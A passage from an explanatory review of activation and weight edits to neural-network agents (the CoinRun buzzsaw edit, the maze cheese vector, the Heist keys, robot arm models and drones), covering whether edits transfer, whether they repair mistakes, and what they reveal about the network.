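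Some information may be impossible to remove. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that when a concept is correlated with the task, preserving what the task needs may necessarily leave the concept partly predictable. In CoinRun, the terrain might partly indicate where buzzsaws are likely to be. But the unedited agent still receives the terrain when the buzzsaws are invisible, so the 32.20 per cent baseline already includes the effect of any such clues, and they can't explain why the edit fell short of it.

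## Whether an edit carries over to other levels, networks and games

Finding an edit takes work, so a researcher would like to reuse it when the object is elsewhere on the screen, or in a new level, a network from another training run, or a different game. The CoinRun and maze edits differ in how well they carry over to new object positions.

### Another place on the screen

In CoinRun, Hilton and colleagues removed the same direction at every position, so the agent's response to a buzzsaw is removed wherever one appears. The cheese vector has a separate number for every channel at each of 256 positions, so subtracting it removes a cheese response only from the positions that responded to the cheese when the program calculated the vector.

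In one row of an invented channel, cheese produces a response of 3 at its own position, 2 at adjacent positions, and 1 two positions away. The vector comes from a maze with the cheese at position 3.

```
position                       1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
cheese vector                  1   2   3   2   1   0   0   0

cheese at position 4           0   1   2   3   2   1   0   0
  after subtraction           -1  -1  -1   1   1   1   0   0

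cheese at position 6           0   0   0   1   2   3   2   1
  after subtraction           -1  -2  -3  -1   1   3   2   1
```

If the cheese has moved by one position, the subtraction still lowers the highest response from 3 to 1. If it has moved by three, the highest response stays at 3, so the later layers still receive the full peak of the cheese signal. Setting the whole channel to zero, which is roughly what the CoinRun edit does, would remove the response in both cases.

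The real cheese vector has a similarly short range. Mini and colleagues found that a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, or about 1.3 positions in a channel. They estimated this from examples and didn't count successes at each distance. Mazes 0 and 795, numbered by the seeds that generate them, have different walls but cheese in the same place, and the vector from maze 0 makes the mouse ignore the cheese in maze 795. The same vector has no effect in maze 3.

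A vector tied to one position in the image is a minor problem in a maze, because the maze and the cheese stay still while the mouse moves. It would be a serious problem in CoinRun, where the image is centred on the character and a buzzsaw slides across it as the character runs. A vector calculated with the buzzsaw at the right-hand edge would be in the wrong place a few steps later. A program could recalculate the vector at every step, but it would need a copy of the current image without the buzzsaw, and anyone who has that copy can give it to the network directly instead of using the edit.

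Early in the maze project, Turner put the probability that steering vectors would do at least as well as the buzzsaw edit at 70 per cent. On 4 March 2023 he lowered it to 40 per cent because he had realised that buzzsaws move across the visual field. Five days later he raised it to 60 per cent, citing additional results, which probably included the top-right vector. The team's accounts of the maze work contain no test in CoinRun, so they do not resolve the forecast.

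An edit that works everywhere in the image also has a disadvantage, because a channel may detect different things in different places. CoinRun's coin feature also carries the agent's speed in the top left corner. An activation edit restricted to the right half of the image, where the coins appear, could hide coins without changing the speed reading. An ordinary weight edit can't be restricted this way, because the network applies the same filter at every position.

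Retargeting avoids the choice between the two, because the experimenter decides where to write the value each time.

### Another level

The best evidence that an edit can carry over to new levels comes from CoinRun. Hilton's group found their directions in a few thousand images of play, and the edits had large effects across 10,000 randomly generated levels. But all these levels came from the same generator, so the result doesn't extend to levels built by other rules. When Langosco's group moved the coin, for example, the network's coin feature no longer stood out.

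For the maze there are only individual examples. Turner took top-right vectors, which normally attract the mouse to the corner of the maze they come from, and added them in other mazes:

| Vector from | Added in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maze 0 | Maze 2 | The mouse goes to the top-right corner and ignores the cheese |
| Maze 0 | Maze 28 | The mouse tends to go up and then right, but doesn't quite reach the corner |
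| Maze 1 (small) | Maze 60 (larger) | The mouse goes to the middle of the maze |

Mini and colleagues say that the vector "often" transfers, but give no success rate. Turner is surprised that it transfers at all, since information about the corner could easily be mixed up with information about the walls. The vector is zero far from the added corridor, so it contains nothing about the distant walls, which partly explains why it transfers.

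The vector from maze 1 is the most informative because it had no effect in maze 1 itself. Padding probably explains why its effect differed between mazes 1 and 60. The network always receives an image of the full 25 by 25 grid, with padding wherever a small maze leaves space empty. If the padding surrounds the maze, the maze's top-right corner lies near the middle of the image. The vector would then mark a place near the middle, where maze 60 has corridors the mouse can walk to. In maze 1, the mouse may have been heading there anyway, so the vector had nothing to change.

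Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the network tracks how much "priority" to give to the top-right corner, and that the vector raises this priority. If so, a vector from any maze should send the mouse to the top-right corner of maze 60. But the mouse went to the middle, which suggests that the vector specifies a place in the image. The successful transfer from maze 0 to maze 2 fits this explanation if their top-right corners are in roughly the same place in the image.

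A researcher could test this by calculating vectors from mazes of every size and adding each one in the same large maze. If the vectors specify places, the mouse's destination should move outwards from the middle as the source maze gets larger. If they raise the priority of reaching the corner, the mouse should always go there.

A vector that fails to transfer is a minor problem in this game, because calculating a new one takes only two runs of the network. The researcher does need images of the same level with and without the object, which are easy to make with a maze editor but may be impossible to get with a camera.

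### Another network

The 5 by 5 network that Mini and colleagues edited was one of 15 that Langosco's group trained. All 15 have the same design and learned the same game with the same algorithm. They differ only in the size of the region where the cheese could appear during training, which ranged from just the top-right square to 15 by 15 squares.

Turner deliberately avoided looking at results from the other 14 before making a forecast. He gave an 80 per cent probability that the cheese vector would obviously work in at least seven of them. By "work" he meant that in mazes where the mouse normally goes to the cheese, subtracting the vector would substantially reduce the number of squares from which it heads there. He then loaded the other networks into the same program, and concluded that he had been too pessimistic:

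- In the 1 by 1 network, the mouse never goes out of its way for the cheese, so there is no cheese-seeking to remove and the edit works only in a vacuous sense.
- In the 2 by 2 network, the mouse rarely moves towards the cheese. In the maze Turner shows, the edit changes its move on a single square, right next to the cheese. He calls this case somewhat ambiguous.
- In the 14 by 14 network, the unedited mouse heads for the cheese from the other side of the maze. After the edit it weakly avoids the cheese, and Turner calls the result "less clean". He suspects that a smaller coefficient might work better.
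- In the remaining networks, the method works much as it does in the 5 by 5 network.

The procedure carried over, but Turner calculated a new vector for each network from that network's own activations. The layer seems to have carried over too, since Turner had chosen it for the 5 by 5 network and doesn't report searching for another.

These results are less precise than those for the 5 by 5 network. Turner judged the effect by looking at maps of the mouse's moves, and shows only a few of the networks, with one maze for each. The program's charts use stored data from the 5 by 5 network, so there are no comparable measurements at decision squares for the other networks.

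The networks are also closely related. Mini and colleagues fitted their statistical model of the mouse's choices separately to each of the 13 networks from 3 by 3 upwards, using about 550 mazes per network. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the top-right corner or many steps from the decision square. The third distance in the model, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, had a less consistent effect. Its weight was zero in three networks and had the opposite sign in a fourth, which further weakens the case that visual closeness attracts the mouse.

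In CoinRun, Hilton's group edited only one network, so it isn't clear how often training produces a buzzsaw direction that can be removed so cleanly. Finding out wouldn't require new training, because the group published the weights of two networks for each number of training levels it tried, as well as networks for all 16 Procgen games. One could find and remove a buzzsaw direction in both networks trained on 100,000 levels and count deaths as before. This would probably fail in the networks trained on 100 levels, because the diversity hypothesis predicts few recognisable features there and the group found few.

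### A game with several goals

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, extended the maze work to another Procgen game, Heist. The agent walks through a maze to a gem, which may be behind up to three locked doors. It has to collect blue, green and red keys in that order, and each key opens the lock of its own colour. The researchers wanted to know how a network chooses among several possible targets.

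The small network has the five-layer design that Hilton's group developed for CoinRun, and it trained for about 800 million steps on freshly generated levels. It didn't learn the game when trained on a fixed set of a few hundred levels. The trained agent solves almost every level. It also keeps to the usual order even when it doesn't need to. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, where each of the four arms holds a key or the gem, it goes to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

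To look for an equivalent of the cheese channels, the researchers recorded the agent walking through a T-shaped maze. At every step they swapped the object at the end of the route, which gave them four versions of the same walk, one for each of the three keys and one for the gem. No channel in the later layers was specific to one object. The same channels were active in all four versions, and their activations followed almost the same course, with an average correlation of 0.96 in layer 3a and 0.93 in layer 4a. Changing the object only shifted their overall level. For example, a hypothetical channel might go from −6 to −4 during the walk to a blue key and from −3 to −1 during the walk to a green one.

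Shared channels are a problem for the kind of edit that worked in CoinRun, because removing a direction that all the keys share would affect the agent's response to all of them. The researchers tried the maze method, using vectors like those of Mini and colleagues to steer the agent towards or away from particular objects, but found it vastly less effective than a much cruder edit.

The cruder edit adds the same number to every activation in a layer, in every channel and at every position. In the cross-shaped maze, with the objects randomly assigned to the arms, it had these effects:

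| Layer | Number added | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| 4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| 4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| 2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| 2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |

In layer 1a, the best offset sent the agent to the gem half the time. The agent could still find its way around, although at the most extreme offsets it more often failed to collect anything. The edit doesn't depend on where the objects are, since the same offset is added at every position and the objects' places varied between trials. But it doesn't carry over from layer to layer. Adding a positive number leads the agent to the green key in layer 4a but to the red key in layer 2a, and the researchers say it is hard to predict which value will lead where.

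The researchers explain the switch from blue to green by how activations change during a level. In the layers they examined, strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and the activations around an object jump towards zero once the agent has collected it. In one level, the average of channel 18 in layer 4a rises from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 near the end. Adding 4.8 at the start gives −7.8, a value that would normally occur later in the level, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This doesn't explain why subtracting 5.8 leads to the red key, since the resulting −18.4 is further than the original value from those seen later in the level. The researchers speculate about some kind of wraparound effect but have no explanation.

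A more controlled edit supports their account of the negative regions. They set the activations to zero in the regions covering three arms of the cross, which left the walls and paths unchanged. The agent went to the fourth arm every time. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the zeroed arms. They discarded channels one at a time and found that a set of 13 of the layer's 32 was enough to repel the agent every time. Removing one more channel lowered the success rate by up to 25 per cent.

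Zeroing a region affects whatever is in that region, unlike the CoinRun edit, which affects one kind of object wherever it is. Zeroing a region would be a poor way to make an agent ignore blue keys, because somebody would first have to locate the blue key in each level.

The researchers also checked whether combinations of channels hid separate features for each object. They trained five sparse autoencoders on each of layers 3a and 4a, with four times as many features as channels. Individual features could still redirect the agent to several objects, depending on how strongly the researchers activated them. The researchers conclude that shared encoding is a property of the network itself. This evidence seems weaker to me than they suggest, because an autoencoder with 128 features for 32 channels can reconstruct the activations almost perfectly by more or less copying the channels, and it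 would then copy any shared encoding too.

The number of targets alone does not determine whether a network develops separate or shared channels for them. In CoinRun, a network of the same design has nearly separate channels for buzzsaws, coins and enemies. One possible reason is that these objects require different responses from the agent, whereas it does the same thing with every key, though at different times.

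The choice of layer may also matter. The Heist autoencoders did not separate objects in layers 3a and 4a, and those layers also contain mixtures of objects in CoinRun. But Heist's first layer, 1a, has specialised channels. Five identify the blue key with more than 90 per cent accuracy, five the red key, and three the gem. Blinding the Heist agent to one key might therefore work better in that layer, though nobody seems to have tried it.

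The results come from a single small network, and mostly from one saved stage of its training. The negative regions also appear at other stages, but the details of individual channels change. Most of the successful single-channel edits used values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they may work through a route the network doesn't use in ordinary play. Zeroing a region is better evidence, because zero is within the normal range.

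Steering vectors also failed in Craftax, a two-dimensional game in the style of *Minecraft* in which the agent fights monsters, gathers resources and makes tools. *Searching for Goals* describes a network with 5 million weights that receives a symbolic description of the game, not an image. Simple classifiers could predict the agent's likely goals from its activations, but no better than classifiers that used the symbolic description. Steering with the directions that the activation classifiers had learned didn't change what the agent pursued.

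Editing weights was more useful. The researchers retrained copies of the network on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original network. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copy. This is more targeted than replacing the whole network, but it still requires retraining a copy for every new goal.

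### Robot arms that follow instructions

More recent work applies similar edits to vision-language-action models, which control robots. These networks are much larger, with up to several billion weights, and usually learn from recorded demonstrations. They take camera images and a written instruction, and output movements. Each word or part of a word in the instruction, and each patch of the image, is a token with its own list of activations. An editor can therefore change how the network processes a word without changing the text.

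In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) edited the features of π0.5, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. In one pair of simulated scenes, there are two black bowls, and the robot is told which one to put on a plate, for example the one on the stove. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations, switched off the features most specific to "stove", and switched on those for "wooden cabinet". In one setting, the robot took the bowl from the cabinet in all 20 attempts, although the instruction still specified the one on the stove. Switching on random features instead of the "wooden cabinet" ones never had this effect.

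How many features to change depended on the scene, even between two scenes that are mirror images of each other. The figures are successes out of 20 for edits to the first layer:

| Change of goal | 16 features per word | All suitable features, up to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| From stove to cabinet | 20 | 8 |
| From cabinet to stove | 8 | 20 |

Removing one "stove" feature reduced success at the original task to below 20 per cent in the first scene but left it at 90 per cent in the second. A researcher who tested only one scene would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

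Perales Valdes and Garg also redirected the robot without the autoencoders. They calculated a plain difference vector by averaging over 256 images from demonstrations, and added it to the activations of the goal word. At twice its natural size, the vector redirected the robot in 8 to 10 of 10 attempts, while random vectors of the same size never did. Like the cheese vector, it is the same at every step. It doesn't go out of date as a buzzsaw vector would, because the goal word stays in the same place in the instruction while the arm and the objects move around in the image.

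Edits to words can also work when the objects start in new places. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports 60 trials in which a robot had to put one of two objects in a basket, with the positions of the objects and the basket randomised. A fixed edit to the object's name made the robot put the other object in the basket in 93.3 per cent of trials when the edit used features with three coordinates each, and in 75.0 per cent when it used ordinary sparse-autoencoder features.

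The same researchers also edited image patches, which changed the robot's first planned movement in scenes they hadn't used to choose the features. They didn't test whether the patch edits last through a whole task. They say that would require the edit to follow the relevant regions as they move through the image, which is the difficulty Turner saw with buzzsaws.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) give a physical example of an edit tied to a place. They recorded activations while π0.5 controlled a real robot arm, and later wrote them back while the arm was supposed to do a different task. When they moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres before the replay, the arm went to the recorded spot in all 50 trials. It picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed its gripper on nothing. Without the edit, the arm went to the object's new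 position.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the model represents a task as a movement tied to fixed coordinates. The 50 out of 50 result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because they replaced the activations in the last two of the 18 layers that generate movements. Writing back recorded activations that late in the network is not very different from replaying the movements themselves.

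They also tried this kind of replacement in simulation on several models. π0.5 followed the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, but SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 scored only 52.1 and 57.0 per cent on a similar measure. An edit at the words of the instruction carried over better, restoring the choice of goal in four of five designs when the robot had received no instruction. The fifth, which has no separate pathway for language, didn't respond.

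The layer at which an edit works also differs between models. In π0.5, replacing the activations of the goal word can change which object the robot picks up only as far as layer 2, and where it picks the object up from only as far as layer 6. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) added a fixed vector to the instruction at layer 8 of OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights, and redirected the robot in 12 of 18 attempts. Fixed vectors and one-time replacements at layers 12 to 20 failed in all 158 attempts.

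By layer 16, OpenVLA has moved most of the information that determines its first action from the instruction to the last token before the action. The model produces each movement as a series of tokens, and the later ones can still draw on the unedited instruction, so changing that token once isn't enough. When Srivastava and Aqlan also replaced the activations at every action token at layer 24, they redirected the robot in 15 of 18 attempts. That edit needs a parallel run of the network with the other instruction, whereas the fixed vector at layer 8 can be calculated in advance from other episodes.

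## Whether an edit can repair a mistake

Blinding the CoinRun agent made it die more often, and subtracting the cheese vector turned the mouse away from its reward. Hilton's group ended their 2020 paper with a list of open questions, including whether editing can improve a model or only degrade it.

An edit repairs a mistake if the agent makes that mistake less often, keeps its other abilities, and still does better in levels that weren't used to design the edit. Suppose an edit made the mouse go down at every fork. The mouse would find the cheese more often in mazes with cheese at the bottom, but the edit wouldn't be a repair, because the mouse could no longer reach cheese at the top.

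Removing an ability is easier than adding one. To dodge a buzzsaw, the network has to detect it, pass the signal on and turn that signal into a jump. An editor can prevent the dodge by breaking any one of these steps, but can add a dodge only if all three work.

Removing a signal can still repair a mistake if the network already has the right signal but a wrong one outweighs it. Suppose that at a fork, the path towards the corner scores 2 and the path towards the cheese scores 1. If the editor sets the corner signal to zero, the scores become 0 and 1, and the mouse will probably turn towards the cheese. In a network that doesn't detect cheese, the scores start at 2 and 0, and the same edit leaves both at 0. The editor would then have to build a cheese detector and connect it to the moves, which is more or less what training does.

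The maze network detects the cheese, and the mouse often goes to it, so this network is the better candidate for a repair. Adding the cheese vector, the most obvious attempt, made almost no difference.

### Switching off a channel for "up"

The closest thing to a repair in these agents comes from the 2023 follow-up on the maze network, whose author also tried zeroing 16 channels at once. In two mazes that differ by a single wall, the activations of channel 121 in the last convolutional layer summed to 36.7 when the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese and 1.9 when it had to go right. Other mazes showed the same pattern, with a high total when the mouse had to go up.

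The pattern is reliable only when the cheese is in the top-right 5 by 5 region, where it always was during training. In those mazes, a total above 30 means the path to the cheese almost certainly starts upwards. When the cheese is elsewhere, the total is often high when the path to the *corner* starts upwards. The mouse still went up in about 95 per cent of these mazes at decision squares where the total was above 30, and it usually missed the cheese.

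Channel 73 does the same for "right". When its total was above 30, the mouse went right in 98 per cent of mazes, wherever the cheese was. When the cheese was in the training region, going right always led to it. When the cheese was elsewhere, going right led to it in 33 per cent of mazes and to the corner in 65 per cent. The later layers apparently respond to these channels in the same way in both settings, but the channels no longer track the cheese when it is outside the training region.

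To test whether channel 121 causes the mistake, the researcher set all its activations to zero at every step and let the mouse play 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares, with the cheese always in the bottom-right corner. (In 25 by 25 mazes the mouse hardly ever finds cheese there.) The unedited mouse played the same mazes:

| | Unedited mouse found the cheese | Unedited mouse didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Edited mouse found the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
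| Edited mouse didn't | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The edit raised the success rate from 40 to 52 per cent, a gain that chance can't explain. In 157 mazes only the edited mouse succeeded, and in 35 only the unedited mouse did. The difference is 122 mazes, with a standard error of about 14, so the 95 per cent interval for the gain runs from roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. The four percentages in the table add up to 98, so about 20 mazes are missing. Even if only the unedited mouse had succeeded in all of those, the gain would still be 10 points.

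The researcher used other mazes to find the channel, so the gain holds in new levels. But they put the cheese in the bottom-right corner because "up" should seldom help there. The published results include no success rates for the edited mouse with the cheese near the top-right corner, where "up" is usually right and the unedited mouse does well. If mazes like the 1,000 in the test made up a tenth of all mazes, a loss of 1.4 percentage points in the rest would cancel the gain.

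The edited mouse can evidently still go up. It starts in the bottom-left corner, so it has to go up at some point to reach the bottom-right corner unless the whole bottom row is open, which is rare in a maze of this size. It reached the cheese there in half the mazes. Other channels probably make up for the loss, since the researcher also lists channel 71 as "up" and two more as "up or left" and "up or right". The edit may therefore do little damage near the top-right corner, but nobody can tell without testing it there. Until then, it is a correction only for mazes where somebody already knows roughly where the cheese is.

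Researchers who edit language models have begun to test repairs more strictly. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair*, edited models that have to choose between calling a tool, asking for more information, answering directly and declining. In Phi-3.5-mini, the edit turned 107 wrong decisions into right ones and 46 into different wrong ones. It also spoiled 52 of the 93 correct decisions it touched. The usual score, 107 − 52 = +55, shows neither problem. Li and Li then tested three more models under rules they had fixed in advance. The edit beat each of 59 random directions in all three, but only Qwen3-8B qualified as repaired. Of its decisions that moved away from the original error, 73 per cent reached the right answer, with a confidence interval of 60 to 85 per cent, above the required 50. The other two models had promising averages, but their intervals included 50 per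 cent. Even the Qwen3-8B result is weak evidence about harm to correct decisions, because the edit touched only six of them. To meet these standards, the maze experiment would also have to record where the mouse went whenever it missed the cheese.

### Repairs in robots

Abbas and Seraj (2026) come much closer to a full repair in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*. They worked on π0.5, the robot model that other researchers had redirected from one bowl to another. When told to put the cube then the banana in the bowl, the simulated robot usually grasped the cube but dropped it on the way. Telling it to put the cube in the bowl and then put the banana in the bowl raised its success from 3 to 22 out of 32 attempts. The robot could therefore do the task, and Abbas and Seraj conclude that the network had linked "in the bowl" only to the banana.

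They changed the weights so that the original wording would produce nearly the same activations as the explicit one. Take a single output that is a weighted sum of inputs *k*, and suppose that it should rise by *v*. The smallest change in the weights that achieves this is

Δ*w* = *v* × *k* / ‖*k*‖²

With *k* = (2, 1) and *v* = 1, the change is (0.4, 0.2), which raises the output for *k* by 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. The output doesn't change for an input perpendicular to *k*, such as (1, −2), but it rises by 0.8 for an input that overlaps with *k*, such as (0, 4), which may be a side effect. The real edit solves the same problem for 72 inputs at once in each of 17 layers, with a small extra term that limits the size of the change.

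On 128 new starting situations, the edit raised the robot's successes from 27 to 106. It fixed 81 failed attempts and broke 2 successful ones, while a random change of the same size didn't help. Abbas and Seraj also ran the edited model on 15 other tasks. It improved on two, and they detected no harm on the other 13. Some of those tests had as few as 16 attempts, so they could have missed moderate harm. Still, the evidence for this edit is much better than the evidence for the maze edit on all three parts of the definition.

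Abbas and Seraj also ran the unedited model twice from the same starting situations, and about a third of the outcomes changed. The maze experiment had no such rerun, so some of its 157 gains and 35 losses are probably luck, although luck alone would not produce so many more gains than losses.

The edit's location in the network also affected how well it worked. On 64 new situations, the unedited robot model succeeded 5 times. The edit raised this to 55 when Abbas and Seraj made it in the part of the network that processes the instruction, but only to 20 in the part that generates movements. The smallest sufficient change to the final output layer lowered it to 0. Channel 121 is also close to the output, and by that stage the maze network already fails to distinguish the way to the corner from the way to the cheese. An edit in an earlier layer might correct that failure, though results from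 a robot model are only weak evidence about a maze network.

Edits aimed at other faults, such as confusing similar objects or lacking a suitable grasp, did not help. Abbas and Seraj suggest that weight edits work best when the model already behaves correctly on some input, because the editor can copy that behavior. For the mouse, one could wall off the route to the corner and see whether it goes to the cheese instead. If it does, the activations from that maze might serve as a target for an edit in the original maze.

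*Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports a related attempt in which small weight edits improved a robot's performance on three tasks. It compares these edits with reversed edits and with random edits of the same neurons.

An edit can also be applied only when the agent is about to make a mistake. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Activation Editing*, did this for drones trained by reinforcement learning to fly among obstacles. They trained a classifier to recognise activations that come shortly before a collision, and a second small network to predict how those activations would change as the collision approached. During flight, whenever the classifier detects danger over several steps, the program replaces the current activations with the predicted ones. The drone then reacts as if the collision were closer and evades it earlier.

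The edit reduced collisions by nearly 90 per cent in 2,600 simulated situations. The drones could already avoid obstacles, so the edit only had to trigger that ability sooner. The unedited drones had collided at least once in every situation tested, so the test had little chance to show the edit causing new collisions. Das and colleagues argue that new collisions are unlikely, because the classifier is right on 99.3 per cent of safe flights and the edit rarely switches on during them. The method requires recorded collisions and two extra trained networks, so it is only partly an edit by hand.

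This kind of switch might suit channel 121, which is harmful in some mazes and useful in others. But the classifier would have to detect when the channel points to the corner instead of the cheese, and somebody would need labelled mazes to train it.

### Changing the training instead

Nobody seems to have published an edit that makes the coin-skipping CoinRun agent collect the coin. Its network may not represent the coin at all, in which case removing the tendency to run right would leave the agent without a goal. The existing remedies all change the training.

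The simplest fix is to include training levels in which the coin is not at the end. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with different proportions of randomly placed coins. When only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents ran past the coin much less often, and higher proportions helped further. The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level during training, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level.

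The same amount of variation isn't enough in the maze. A 5 by 5 region spans 20 per cent of the width and height of the largest mazes, yet the mouse trained with it still often goes to the corner. Langosco and colleagues found that larger regions gave better results, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose that the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels, and that reaching it earns 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages about 0.99, so if training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may well stop at this mouse. The proposed remedy selects levels by regret, the difference between the best achievable reward in a level and the reward the agent actually gets:

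regret = best achievable reward − agent's reward

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when the cheese is elsewhere. A training program that keeps returning to the levels with the highest regret will therefore concentrate on the rare levels with cheese outside the corner, so the mouse can no longer do well by ignoring the cheese.

The experiments used three small grid games and varied the share of informative levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. In the game with cheese in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of levels to be informative, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1 per cent and some with less. In a game where the cheese usually lies on a dish, ordinary training needed only about 1 per cent. In the third game, the agent collects keys to open chests, and regret-based selection did badly in one version of it. The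 program estimated the best achievable reward from the best result so far, which is too low if the agent has never played the level well. One regret-based method then did worse than ordinary training.

The training remedy in *CoinRun* needs no rewards in the new levels. After ordinary training, the agent explores 50 levels with moved coins. A proprietary algorithm compares the images with those from training and produces two candidate goals, roughly "reach the end" and "get the coin". A person looks at one typical image for each and chooses the right goal, and the agent trains on it for another 100,000 steps. It then collected the coin in 71.7 per cent of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for the standard agent and 65.4 per cent for an agent that pursued the average of both goals without a human choice. The remedy is a clear improvement on standard training, but the agent still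 misses the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

These methods differ in what somebody must know or have in advance:

| Method | Needed in advance |
|---|---|
| Zeroing channel 121 | Knowledge that "up" is usually wrong in the mazes to come |
| Random coins in some training levels | Knowledge that the coin's position matters, and rewards in those levels |
| Regret-based selection | A source that sometimes produces informative levels, and reliable rewards in them |
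| Two candidate goals | Images from new levels, and a person to choose between the goals |

Regret-based selection doesn't require anyone to identify the wrong goal beforehand. However, the program can select an informative level only if the source produces one or the program can create one by altering existing levels.

Most of these remedies apply to an agent in training. Retraining an agent may not erase a wrong goal it has already learned, according to *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in 8 by 8 mazes. Twelve learned a single goal, and 96 learned one goal and then another, with 3 million training steps per goal. The researchers then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. After the second stage, agents still favoured features of their first goal, even when those features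 were not part of the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents also learned less about what was new in the second.

Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a value and adding up the values of an object's features. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a target. Here is a simplified version with a target of 2, in which the agent learns every feature equally fast:

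| | Red | Cross | Ring | Red cross | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After retraining on red rings | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

Because red already has a value of 1, the second stage only has to add 1 in total, half to red and half to ring. The agent now seeks red rings, but it would still choose a red cross over a red ring because the second stage did not lower the value of crosses.

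The real agents learn some features faster than others, and the researchers trained each agent only once. A version of their model that leaves out the order of the stages predicts the agents' choices almost as well, so order seems to matter less than the set of goals. Even so, the result fits a guess by the researcher who studied channel 121, that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and that later training on the cheese never fully removed this. In the simplified example, the remedy would be to put red crosses that give no reward in the second-stage mazes, so that the agent gets less reward if it goes to them.

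## What a successful edit proves about the network

Researchers also use edits to test claims about what a network does. In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, the researcher who studied channel 121 proposed that the final layers treat a high total in this channel as meaning "the path to the cheese starts upwards". If so, changing the channel should change where the mouse goes, and it did. The inference has four steps:

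1. A channel carries information X, and the later layers use it to produce behaviour Y.
2. If so, changing the channel should change Y in a predictable way.
3. An edit changes Y in that way.
4. Therefore, the channel carries X and the later layers use it to produce Y.

Step 4 doesn't follow by logic alone, because something else could have caused the same change. How far the result supports the claim depends on how likely it would have been under a rival claim:

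odds after the edit = odds before × P(result | claim) / P(result | rival)

Suppose that zeroing channel 121 has a 90 per cent chance of making the mouse go up less often if the channel means "the path to the cheese starts upwards", and a 1 per cent chance if the later layers don't use it. If the mouse then goes up less often, the odds of the first explanation over the second are multiplied by 90. But the chance is also 90 per cent if the channel means "the path to the corner starts upwards", or simply "go up", so the edit gives no reason to prefer the cheese reading to either of these. The best evidence against the cheese reading came from watching the unedited network, where the channel often follows the path to the corner once the cheese is outside the training region.

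The buzzsaw edit in CoinRun is stronger evidence for its label because the prediction was narrower. If the edit had removed a detector for all hazards, deaths by enemy should also have increased, but they didn't. The result would still be the same whether the direction represents "there is a buzzsaw here" or "jump over this buzzsaw".

### Perception or motivation

The same ambiguity lies behind a dispute over channel 55 in the maze network. Mini and colleagues say their edits work through the network's "internal motivational API", a set of controls that lets an outsider change what the network pursues. When the team first published its results in 2023, it presented channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter asked why the channel wasn't simply the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, arguing that if somebody moves the cheese, the obvious thing to change is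 the mouse's model of its location.

Turner replied that changing where the agent believes the cheese is is one way to change its cheese-seeking motivation. By "motivation" he means the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to some place in the maze, which depends on where the cheese is if there is any. He argues that any motivation must eventually reduce to simple operations that aren't motivations themselves. He expects people to find this strange at first, because each part they examine will seem only to detect where the cheese is.

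Grietzer's reason was more specific to this network. Several channels record the cheese's location, but channels such as 42 and 88 seem to start different computations, each of which makes the mouse more likely to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. He therefore thinks of each channel as a perceptual gate to a separate, conditional pursuit of the cheese.

The commenter agreed that motivation must reduce to simple parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give much control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, no fixed change to its beliefs will reliably make it do something like put the red balls in the blue basket. The commenter would reserve the word "values" for parts that do allow this kind of control, if an agent has any. Turner agreed that editing beliefs wouldn't scale this way and said he was more interested in how training builds motivations.

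The dispute is therefore partly about words. Both sides accept that channel 55 carries the cheese's location and that later layers use it to pursue the cheese. The remaining factual question is whether this layer already determines how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse, or whether later layers do.

The network's design suggests that later layers determine whether the mouse goes for the cheese, at least when the cheese is far away. The mouse's choice depends on how far the cheese is from the corner and how many steps it is from the decision square, and both distances can be much greater than eight maze squares. An activation in channel 55's layer can depend only on the part of the image within about eight squares of it, so it can't depend on a corner or fork farther away.

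The resampling tests, which copy the activations of the eleven cheese-tracking channels from another maze, support the same conclusion. When the cheese in the other maze was near the top-right corner, the mouse went to the copied location. When it was in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead, as it often does with real cheese there. The later layers therefore seem to receive a location and then determine whether the mouse goes to it. If the copied signal simply directed the mouse to a location, the mouse would presumably have gone there in both cases.

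### Subtracting the cheese and hiding it

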